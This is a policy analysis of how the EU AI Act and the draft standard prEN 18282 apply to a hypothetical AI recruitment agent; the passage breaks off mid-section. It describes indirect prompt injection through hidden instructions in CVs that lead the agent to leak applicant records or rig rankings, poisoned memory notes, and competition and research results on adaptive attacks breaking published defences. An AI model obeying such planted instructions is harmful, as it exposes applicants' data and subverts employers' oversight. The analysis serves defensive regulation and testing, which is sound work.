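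Nannini and colleagues argue that a person must be able to step in before an agent takes an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing an outsider, if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. To keep approval from holding up the agent's other work, they suggest that the software block only that action and anything that depends on it. The recruitment agent could finish reading and ranking while its emails waited for the recruiter's approval.

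prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other documents. This works well for passwords and servers, but less well for an agent's permissions, even though ordinary security standards cover access control. In an ordinary access review, the reviewer checks whether an account needs each permission. The recruitment agent's account does need to read the database and send email, so the reviewer would probably approve both. To see the danger, the reviewer would also have to know that the agent reads strangers' documents and may obey instructions in them.

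The draft also does not require a provider to apply an ordinary security standard, because it has no normative references, the other documents that must be applied together with a standard. Unless the draft's own clauses restrict permissions, a provider could follow all of them and still give the agent far more access than it needs.

Other documents fill only part of this gap:

- The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, so according to Nannini and colleagues it reaches agents whether or not they are high-risk. Seventeen standards for particular product categories are in preparation under it. The categories they mention include browsers, firewalls and routers, but not agents.
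- ISO/IEC 27090 is an international document on AI security that was close to publication in spring 2026. It deals with prompt injection and with agents that gain extra privileges through chains of tools. But it offers guidance without testable requirements, and following it creates no presumption of conformity.

It is unclear how far prEN 18282 itself deals with permissions. Nannini and colleagues write that the January 2026 draft flags open-ended code execution as a risk and includes where to enforce privileges in its scope, but they could not quote its clauses. The May draft's table of contents has no heading on agents, tools or privileges.

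The May draft defines "configuration" to include "integration settings", a phrase that a provider or an authority could easily read as covering the way a developer connects an agent to its tools. Since a weakness in configuration can be a model flaw, an email tool that accepts any address might fall under clause 10.5, which has parts on preventing such flaws and controlling their effects. But a small company should not have to combine two definitions to find its most important safeguard. CEN and CENELEC could add a short requirement to the final text that the provider record, for each tool, what the agent can do after reading untrusted content, and enforce that limit outside the model.

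### Changes after sale

Agents usually change after they are sold. Providers add tools and replace models, employers change settings, and some agents save notes that influence later tasks. Under Article 3(23), such a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the provider makes the change, that person becomes the provider of the modified system.

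*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to software that ranks job applicants for a retailer. In the clearest case, the retailer's HR department also uses the software to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification if nobody anticipated them. Schnurr finds other changes harder to classify, including retraining on the latest year of applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off in the settings, and switching to a new version of the underlying model.

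Much depends on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment. The table applies the same reasoning to the recruitment agent.

| Change | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The agent uses its documented tools in a different order | Not a substantial modification, if the provider tested and documented this flexibility |
| The provider adds a calendar tool that it assessed before sale | Not a substantial modification |
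| The provider adds an unplanned web browser, so that the agent can look up applicants | Probably a substantial modification, because any web page can now carry hidden instructions |
| The model's developer releases a new version, and the provider adopts it | Depends on whether the first assessment set limits for such a change and the new version stays within them |
| An employer connects a tool that the provider never tested | Possibly a substantial modification, which would make the employer the provider |
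| Saved notes gradually change how the agent ranks people | Hard to say |

The employer in the table might think it was only changing a setting. The provider can protect both of them by listing the tools it has tested and blocking all others.

Saved notes are an example of what Nannini and colleagues call behavioural drift. They distinguish it from adaptation that the provider foresaw and tested, such as looking up a document during a task, and from continued training on new data. For systems that learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Drift is harder to handle because nobody decides on it and it has no clear starting date. Nannini and colleagues attribute the difficulty to EU product law, whose test for a modified product is suited to discrete events such as software updates.

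They recommend that the provider regularly save a copy of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and investigate if the difference exceeds a set limit. Suppose the provider runs the agent repeatedly on the same 200 CVs before sale, and any two runs differ on three to six shortlisting decisions. Six months later, the agent differs from its original results on 25. The provider can tell that this is drift rather than chance only because the early runs measured the agent's normal variation. The saved copies may then show whether the model, a tool or the notes caused the drift.

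Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if it cannot trace the agent's drift. Their reasoning about the requirements is sound, since a provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed can hardly show that it performs consistently. But they wrote in April 2026, before the timetable was amended. The duties for recruitment systems now begin on 2 December 2027, so "currently" is wrong. Their conclusion also should not extend to every agent with a memory, because a provider can limit what the agent saves, clear its notes after each post, or let the recruiter approve them.

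An attacker might also cause the drift, for example with a CV that leads the agent to save a misleading note. The sensible reading is that this is an attack under Article 15(5), and that the provider has to detect it and undo its effects. Read literally, Article 3(23) could also make it a substantial modification, because it does not require the provider to have made the change. The applicant would then become the system's provider under Article 25 and have to carry out a conformity assessment, but nobody would apply the Act this way.

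An agent's purpose can also change without an attack. Schnurr describes a general-purpose agent that drifts into a high-risk use while pursuing a broader task. For instance, a manager might ask an office agent to clear a backlog in the HR inbox, and the agent might rank job applicants to do so. Article 25(1)(c) covers a company that puts a system to a high-risk use, but here no one has clearly chosen that use. Schnurr asks the AI Office to explain who is responsible.

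Schnurr also warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that companies stop improving their products. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from members of the think tank CERRE, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies like these would gain from a lenient reading, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The warning still has merit for security, because a provider that feared a new assessment might delay a repair. But the burden of a new assessment should not be exaggerated, because the provider of the recruitment agent does its own assessment and, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

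Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would suit agents well. A provider might add a tool in March, allow longer notes in May and relax the approval step in July, and each change might look minor on its own. By August, the agent could read more untrusted text, remember it for longer and act on it with less supervision.

For security, the provider can use a simpler test than Article 3(23). Schnurr cites draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, under which the test is whether an update introduces new ways into the system, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or effect of known ones. On this basis, even the calendar tool warrants new tests, because strangers can write text in meeting invitations. Article 15(1) requires the provider to keep the agent secure throughout its life, so the provider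 should run those tests even if the change does not legally count as substantial.

### Who controls which part of the defence

No single company can protect the recruitment agent, because the agent's provider depends on a model it did not train and on tools it may not have made, and the employer decides which accounts to connect.

| Company | What it controls | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
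| Model developer | How readily the model obeys instructions in documents | Article 53, Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk, and help under Article 25(4) |
| Agent provider | Text extraction, tool limits and approval steps | Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements |
| Tool supplier, such as the maker of the applicant database | Which permissions a customer can grant, for example read-only access to chosen records | Help under Article 25(4) |
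| Employer | Which accounts the agent can use and who checks its work | Article 26 |

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, places particular responsibility on model developers because they have the most expertise and resources. One of its researchers, Robin Staes-Polet, presented this view in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the organisation's report on agents. Gardhouse and colleagues also think model developers have far more power than deployers to prevent misuse. Nannini and colleagues focus more on the software around the model, which the agent's provider controls.

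Each view is right about a different attack. Tool limits are the better defence against theft of the database because they work even when the model follows the thief's instructions. They do not prevent manipulated rankings, so defence against that attack depends heavily on how well the developer trained the model to ignore instructions in documents.

The developer's legal duties do not guarantee that training. Article 53 requires the developer to give companies that build on its model a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a developer could satisfy this with general warnings and that the Act gives its customers few ways to demand more. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also carry out adversarial tests, and the Commission's code of practice for such models calls for testing them with tools attached. But those tests are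 for systemic risks, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and a manipulated shortlist is far smaller in scale.

The written agreement under Article 25(4) is more useful to the agent's provider, which could use it to ask for test results on hidden instructions. It is less clear how this works for the applicant database if the employer chose it, because the database company's contract is then with the employer and the agent's provider may never have dealt with that company.

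A supplier might also try to avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses. A clear ban ends the duty to help under the amended Article 25(2), but Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) has no such exception. The supplier might therefore still owe help when its product became a component of the recruitment agent. It might not know that its product had been used this way, because Schnurr finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider.

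A change to one company's product can also cause problems in another's. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where a supplier improves the software that estimates patients' risk before surgery. A separate warning system on the ward uses those estimates and becomes less reliable as a result, even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, the company that makes the recruitment agent's text extractor might release an update that reads comments and hidden layers in documents. The update could help most customers, but it would also give attackers a new place to hide instructions.

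Gardhouse and colleagues are particularly concerned about deployers. The employer chooses the agent's accounts and permissions, but the Act requires relatively little of it. They also doubt that the duty to follow the provider's instructions clearly requires an employer to set up complicated oversight. This doubt is reasonable if the provider only instructs the employer to have a competent person supervise the agent. It is less reasonable if the instruction is specific, such as to connect an email account that can send messages only to current applicants, because Article 26(1) requires the employer to take measures to use the system as instructed. The provider could also prevent the software from starting if the account has wider permissions, which would protect employers that never read the instructions.

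The Act deals with divided control by making one company responsible for the result. Under Article 16, the provider of a high-risk system must ensure that the system meets the requirements, whoever made its parts. This gives the provider a good reason to choose a model and tools whose makers will cooperate, but it does not give a small provider much bargaining power. If a large model developer refuses to share its test results, the provider can test the model itself, restrict the tools further or change supplier.

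### The Future Society's prediction

The Future Society's June 2025 report, *Ahead of the Curve*, predicted that the technical standards then in development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted by Nannini and colleagues). *Regulating AI Agents*, a later paper, makes a similar criticism, but this is not independent support because Amin Oueslati, who wrote the report with Staes-Polet, also co-wrote the paper.

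The prediction came eleven months before the enquiry draft of prEN 18282. The draft covers more than might have been expected from the prediction, including indirect prompt injection and poisoned documents that a system retrieves. But its clause on generative AI is very short, and it has no heading on permissions. Nannini and colleagues add that two recent sources on attacks against agents, Kim's survey and a list of the ten main risks by the security organisation OWASP, came too late for the January drafts.

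The prediction looks right so far, although the word "fully" made it fairly likely to be. It could still turn out wrong on permissions when the standard is published, because the working group can revise the draft after the enquiry. Some of the risks also belong in other standards, such as those on logging and human oversight.

In their May article, Gardhouse and Oueslati asked the Commission to ensure that the standards explicitly address agents. They prioritised human oversight, data that agents collect while running, and accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks. Resistance to attack was not among the three, which is surprising because the same article describes an agent stealing login details.

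### What the Commission has said about agents

The Commission's 2026 publications confirm that the Act applies to agents but do not explain how an agent should meet Article 15(5). *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note of 12 May by the law firm ECIJA, reports that the Commission had updated its official answers to confirm that the Act covers agents, which the note calls "brokers". The answer on the Commission's help desk mentions the bans on harmful manipulation, but not prompt injection or permissions. It also mentions a call for tenders for technical help with AI safety, which includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. The results could eventually help authorities test products like the recruitment agent.

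Two sets of guidelines are also relevant to agents. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, and the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July cover the transparency duties in Article 50. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* quotes a Commission statement that gives "chatbots and AI agents" as examples of systems that interact with people. The provider of the recruitment agent can learn from the July guidelines when to tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, but not how to stop instructions in a CV from taking control of the email tool.

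Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the Commission would issue guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. In June, Schnurr was still waiting for the guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Those two would help the recruitment agent's provider most, because they could settle whether a new model version requires a new assessment and what a model developer has to share. But only CEN and CENELEC can add a clause on permissions to prEN 18282.

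## How resistance to attack is measured and what a pass shows

A provider that has restricted its agent's tools still has to show how well the agent resists attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If the recruitment agent obeys hidden instructions in nine of 300 test CVs, the rate is 3%. A rival agent with a rate of 1% could still be less resistant if its provider used easier attacks or counted only the worst outcomes as successes.

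### What a test has to specify

The provider has to settle several points before testing, because each can change the result. The table's right-hand column gives the closest heading to each point in clause 11 of prEN 18282, taken from the sample on iTeh Standards' page.

| Point to settle | Possible choice for the recruitment agent | Closest heading in clause 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Get the agent to email other applicants' records | 11.5.2, identification of relevant adversarial attacks |
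| The attacker's knowledge | Knows which model the agent uses, but not its system prompt | 11.5.4, attacker knowledge assumptions |
| Number of attempts | 100 CVs, with a chance to see the agent's response to each | 11.5.3, test design and execution |
| Tools and safeguards | The same tools, permissions and filters as in the product on sale | 11.5.3, test design and execution |
| What counts as success | Any email with another applicant's data leaves the account | 11.5.3, test design and execution |
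| What counts as a pass | The highest success rate the provider will accept for this goal | 11.9, acceptance criteria |

According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works well enough. The headings do not show whether those criteria include any numbers, and none mentions how many attempts the attacker gets.

When testing an agent, a provider could easily neglect its tools and safeguards. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act's requirements apply to whole systems, while researchers mostly study models. A test of the language model alone could show how often it follows a hidden instruction, but not whether the email tool would then send the database.

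An attack's success rate can also depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time on a harmless task and treats any repeated tool call as a sign of injection. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. The paper follows the usual practice in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design. This assumption is sensible for a product sold to hundreds of employers, because someone will eventually describe its filters in public.

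The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to take over agents through emails, web pages, code files and similar content. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so the official success rate was 8.5%. Counting only hidden actions suits a study of concealment, but the recruitment agent's provider should count every attack that causes the harmful action, because the applicants' data is lost whether or not the recruiter notices.

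The denominator can also change the success rate. Competitors could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit the attempt for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives 3.2%, while dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. A provider could honestly quote either figure unless the standard specifies the denominator.

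Someone also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A program can check whether an email went to the wrong address, but providers often use another language model to grade free text. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool these graders too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

### How many trials are enough

An attack success rate from a small test is only an estimate. If nine of 300 trials succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. If the provider then repairs the weakness and tests the agent with 300 new CVs, the true success rate could still be above zero even if none of them succeeds.

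But an agent with a small weakness can pass such a test by luck. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit, so the provider would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to bring it down to 0.1%.

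A rate of 1% may sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

An agent could pass all 300 CV tests and still be more likely than not to fail against a data thief who makes 100 attempts. To keep the thief's overall chance of success below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 0.05%. To support that claim, the provider would need around 5,800 trials with no successful attacks.

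Software can easily run 5,800 trials, but writing 5,800 different attacks is hard. If the provider takes 20 attacks and changes the name and job title in each one 290 times, it learns little more than it would from the original 20. The calculation also assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of those the agent will face, but nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the test results, but not for attacks that the testers failed to think of.

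### Attackers who adapt

The 63% figure holds only if attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chance of success on the next. That is a reasonable assumption for a fixed set of test CVs, but a poor one for an attacker who reads each response and revises the next attempt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that such an attacker can find out which parts of a defence are strong and which are weak.

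An attacker can also reuse an attack that works. Dziemian and colleagues repeated a selection of successful attacks, and at least half of those against Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. An attacker whose CV has worked once therefore has a far higher chance of success with it on the next attempt than the average rate, which was 0.5% for the most resistant model.

The recruitment agent gives an applicant little feedback, since she sees only an invitation or a rejection, perhaps days later. But she could practise on another product first. In the competition, 44 of the selected attacks had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Between 44% and 81% of those also worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on a weak model carried over much less often, and none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus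 4.5.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also make repeated attacks look more dangerous than they are. VentureBeat reported a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface in which, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79% by the eighth. Some test cases were probably much harder than others, so the attacker kept failing on the same ones.

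The provider therefore cannot calculate the risk from repeated attempts by multiplying a single rate. It has to let testers attack the same task repeatedly and report how many tasks they had broken after one, ten and 100 attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) did this with a subset of attacks from an earlier competition. One attempt made the agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the share was close to 100% for most models.

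Defences that look strong against fixed attacks can fail completely against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods adjusted to it. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Three of their results come from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools:

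| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |

These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power and tested each defence in isolation. The provider of the recruitment agent would combine a filter with narrow permissions, which limit the damage if an attack gets past the filter.

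They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people as a group succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people competed against one program, but the result supports the draft's separate heading on red-team testing (11.8), because a provider that used only automated attacks could miss weaknesses that a person would find.

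### Results for agents

The two competitions provide the broadest evidence of how agents perform under attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 participants in the 2025 competition made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model failed at least once on every target behaviour, and indirect prompt injection worked better than direct attacks.

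In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap is even clearer by scenario. Attackers succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 against Opus 4.5. Agents that call tools, as the recruitment agent does, were the easiest to attack:

| Type of agent | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
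|---|---|---|
| Calls tools, for example in online shopping, healthcare or finance | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Writes and changes code | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

The intervals are narrow because there were so many attempts. They do not account for differences in skill and effort among the competitors, who chose their own targets. A few competitors carried out a large share of the successful attacks.

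The researchers make too strong a claim when they describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Their reason is that competitors had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But more skilled people might have done better with the same information, and successes were still rising roughly in line with attempts when the competition ended. The rules also excluded attacks that develop over several turns, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often an attacker could extract applicants' data gradually.

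A provider also cannot assume that a more capable model resists attacks better. Across the 13 models, attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.

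These models are a generation or more old, and the newest figures come from AI developers. The results below are for Anthropic's Claude models. The first row comes from Anthropic's page on its browser agent. The rows on Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's article on that model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The rows on Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

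| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
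| Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

Progress has been fast. Opus 5 resisted every attack in the browser test, although OpenAI had conceded in December that the industry may never fully solve prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, a newer model released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on all of the card's prompt injection tests. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

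The recruitment agent's provider can use these figures to choose a model, but not as evidence that its own product is secure. Opus 4.6 blocked every attack in the coding environment but failed to block most of them on a graphical interface, so a good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another. Even if the 129 browser scenarios used to test Opus 5 were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

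The percentages also measure different things. The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of all attacks that succeeded, so it does not show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded. An employer would care about that second figure, because a single successful attack can be enough to steal a database.

### Detectors and false alarms

Many providers add a detector, a program that checks each document for signs of an attack before the agent reads it. Two rates describe how well it works. The true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless documents it flags. A detector that flagged every document would have a perfect true positive rate but would be useless, because it would also flag every harmless document.

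Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and assume that one document in 10,000 carries an attack. A million documents would then give these results:

| | Number of documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

That is about 100 false alarms for each real attack, so a recruiter who opens the flagged CVs would probably soon stop looking carefully.

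The frequency of attacks matters as much as the detector's quality. In the earlier risk calculation, one CV in 200 contained an instruction to rank it first. At that rate, the same detector raises only about two false alarms for each real attack, so checking every flagged CV is worthwhile. Attempts to steal the database were far rarer, at five in 100,000 CVs. A detector used only for those would raise about 200 false alarms for each attempt it caught.

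If one document in 10,000 is hostile, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.01% to raise only about one false alarm per attack. To support that figure at 95% confidence, the provider would have to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. A test set of 1,000 ordinary CVs is too small to distinguish such a detector from one with a false positive rate 20 times higher.

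False alarms also affect applicants. If the agent automatically rejected every flagged CV, 1% of honest applicants would lose their chance of an interview. They might not be a random 1%, because a security specialist who describes prompt injection in her CV is more likely to set off the detector than an accountant. The provider should measure the false positive rate separately for different groups and send flagged CVs to a person.

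A detector's true positive rate depends on the attacks used to test it. Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on four prompt injection detectors. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which a job applicant normally could not. But many of the successful texts did not look suspicious, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many more harmless documents.

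They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, a group that probably includes most applicants who paste a line of white text into a CV. Against the data thief, the provider should rely on the limits on the email tool. In its file, the provider should report both error rates at the same setting, because it can always improve one by making the other worse. It should also report the true positive rate separately for known and adaptive attacks.

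### A fixed threshold or a documented process

To define a pass, the standard could set a maximum attack success rate or require the provider to follow and document a process for identifying attackers, testing against them and deciding what risk to accept.

A fixed threshold is easy to check because an authority could repeat the test and compare the result with the limit. A small provider would also know when it had done enough. The threshold would put pressure on careless companies too. In its impact assessment for the Act, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission acknowledged that most companies have their own reasons to sell a working product, but it wanted legal requirements so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". A fixed threshold would also fit the Commission's request for objectively verifiable criteria. Tamponi and colleagues cite a report in which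 the Commission's Joint Research Centre expects even general standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear".

But how strict the limit is depends on the attacks in the test. With a threshold of 5%, MetaSecAlign would have passed against fixed attacks, which succeeded 2% of the time, and failed against adaptive ones, which succeeded 96% of the time. If the standard left the choice of attacks to providers, they would have a reason to choose weak ones. If it listed the attacks instead, developers would train their models on the list, and the success rate would fall without the agents becoming much safer against other attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating even their own automated attacks as a target for defences.

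A single limit on the attack success rate also cannot suit every kind of harm, because a rate that is acceptable for manipulated shortlists would be far too high for theft of the database.

A documented process handles both problems better because the provider can add new attacks as they appear and set stricter limits for worse harms. It also fits what testing can achieve. According to Nasr and colleagues, no experiment can prove that a defence is robust, so the best evidence is a serious but failed attempt to break it.

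A company can follow a required process without trying very hard. The provider of the recruitment agent could ask one engineer to write 300 hostile CVs in an afternoon, run them, record that none succeeded and explain why it considers the test sufficient. No outsider would check this before sale. Tamponi and colleagues fear that requirements with too much room for interpretation will lead to superficial compliance of this kind.

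The better solution is to fix the conditions of the test instead of a single rate for all systems. Clause 11 could require the provider to:

- assume that the attacker knows the agent's design and can revise each attempt after seeing the response;
- use human testers as well as automated attacks;
- count an attack as successful when the agent takes the harmful action, whether or not the user could notice;
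- report results by number of attempts, with confidence intervals;
- set a limit for each kind of harm before the tests begin, and justify it.

The last requirement matters because a provider that chooses its limit after testing can always choose one it has met. Some of these tests, particularly those with human testers, would be expensive for a small company, so the standard could scale the amount of testing to the possible harm. But it should not let a provider replace adaptive attacks with a fixed list of attacks, because the resulting figure could be badly misleading.

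A fixed threshold still makes sense for limits that ordinary code enforces. If the email tool should accept only approved templates and addresses on the applicant list, no exceptions are acceptable. A single failure means the code has a bug, which the provider can find and fix. The model's rankings will never be that predictable, so the tests should also measure how often a recruiter who checks the shortlist notices a successful attack.

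## How private detection standards could gain legal effect

If prEN 18282 leaves the details of testing open, providers will look elsewhere for tests, and private bodies already offer some. A private standard does not create a presumption of conformity by itself, but a provider may use it as evidence of conformity.

A detection standard specifies how to test a tool that detects attacks, or how well the tool must perform. Suppose the law presumed that a detector is good enough if it catches 95% of a published set of hidden instructions. The provider of the recruitment agent could buy a detector that reaches 95%, put the certificate in its file and leave the email tool unchanged. An authority that disagreed would have to show that the agent was insecure.

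### The private candidates

The best-known candidate is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks released in December 2025 by OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation for software security. Its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers hidden prompts that made office assistants leak data, which is what the data thief attempts with the recruitment agent. The list names risks but does not set a pass mark. A separate OWASP project, the OWASP AI Exchange, is more detailed. Its *AI Security Overview* describes over 300 pages of free material on threats, countermeasures and tests, and says that a top 10 is more for awareness.

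AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data protection. Certified companies have an audit every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

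Two of its controls deal directly with attacks. In the wording that LatticeFlow AI reproduces, control B001 calls for qualified third parties to test the system against hostile inputs. Control B002 calls for monitoring that can detect, alert on and respond to such inputs in real time, but its summary gives no minimum detection rate. A third control is closer to what the recruitment agent needs. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, describes a test in which the assessor tries to make an agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data.

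In October 2025, MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that includes many AI companies, released an early version of a benchmark that compares a model's safety score with and without jailbreak attacks. The results provide little evidence of how an agent that uses tools would handle attacks, because a model can resist jailbreaks and still follow an instruction in a CV it reads.

None of these documents is strictly a detection standard, which would specify a fixed set of attacks and a required detection rate. AIUC's own testing comes closest, but the company decides which attacks to run. Someone would still have to write a private detection standard before it could be adopted and gain legal effect.

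### Two candidates from recognised bodies

Official standards bodies have published two documents on the same subject, which also create no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. One is ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each, and detection is a focal point.

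International standards often become European ones. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) reports that ISO is the source of just under a third of what CEN publishes, and that IEC is the source of 73% of what CENELEC publishes. CEN and CENELEC could adopt ISO/IEC 27090 in the same way, but it is guidance without testable requirements, so the Commission would have little reason to cite it.

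The other document, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, does contain requirements, organised under 13 principles that run from design to disposal. ETSI is one of the three recognised European standards bodies, with CEN and CENELEC. Its website says the standard is "positioned to support" the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. But the Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, and EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU law that EN 304 223 supports. For the standard to give a presumption of conformity, ETSI would need a request from the Commission, an annex that maps the standard to Article 15, and a citation in the Official Journal.

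EN 304 223 shows how quickly an outside text can become a European standard. It began as a voluntary code of practice by the UK government. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains that the code would form the basis of an ETSI specification. ETSI published the specification in 2025. AI Standards Hub describes how national standards bodies then reviewed and voted on a European version. ETSI adopted that version in December of the same year. A private body might find this harder, because the UK text had the backing of a government and its cybersecurity agency.

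### Six routes to legal effect

A private standard could gain legal effect under the AI Act by several routes, which differ in who must act and what the provider gains. The last column gives the estimated chance that a private detection test will take each route before the duties for recruitment systems begin on 2 December 2027.

| Route | Who has to act | What the provider gains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
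| Text copied into a European standard | JTC 21, the national bodies and the Commission | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites the standard | Good for definitions and measures, low for a pass mark |
| Normative reference in a European standard | The same | Presumption that depends on following the private document too | Low |
| Common specification, Article 41 | The Commission and a committee of member states | Presumption of conformity | Low, unless prEN 18282 fails |
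| EU cybersecurity certificate, Article 42(2) | The Commission adopts a scheme, then a certifier or the provider applies it | Presumption for cybersecurity only | Very low |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The provider, in its declaration of conformity | Deemed compliance for cybersecurity only | Moderate as evidence, very low as a rule |
| Benchmark, Article 15(2) | The Commission encourages others to write one | Evidence, without a presumption | Moderate |

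#### Copying text into the standard

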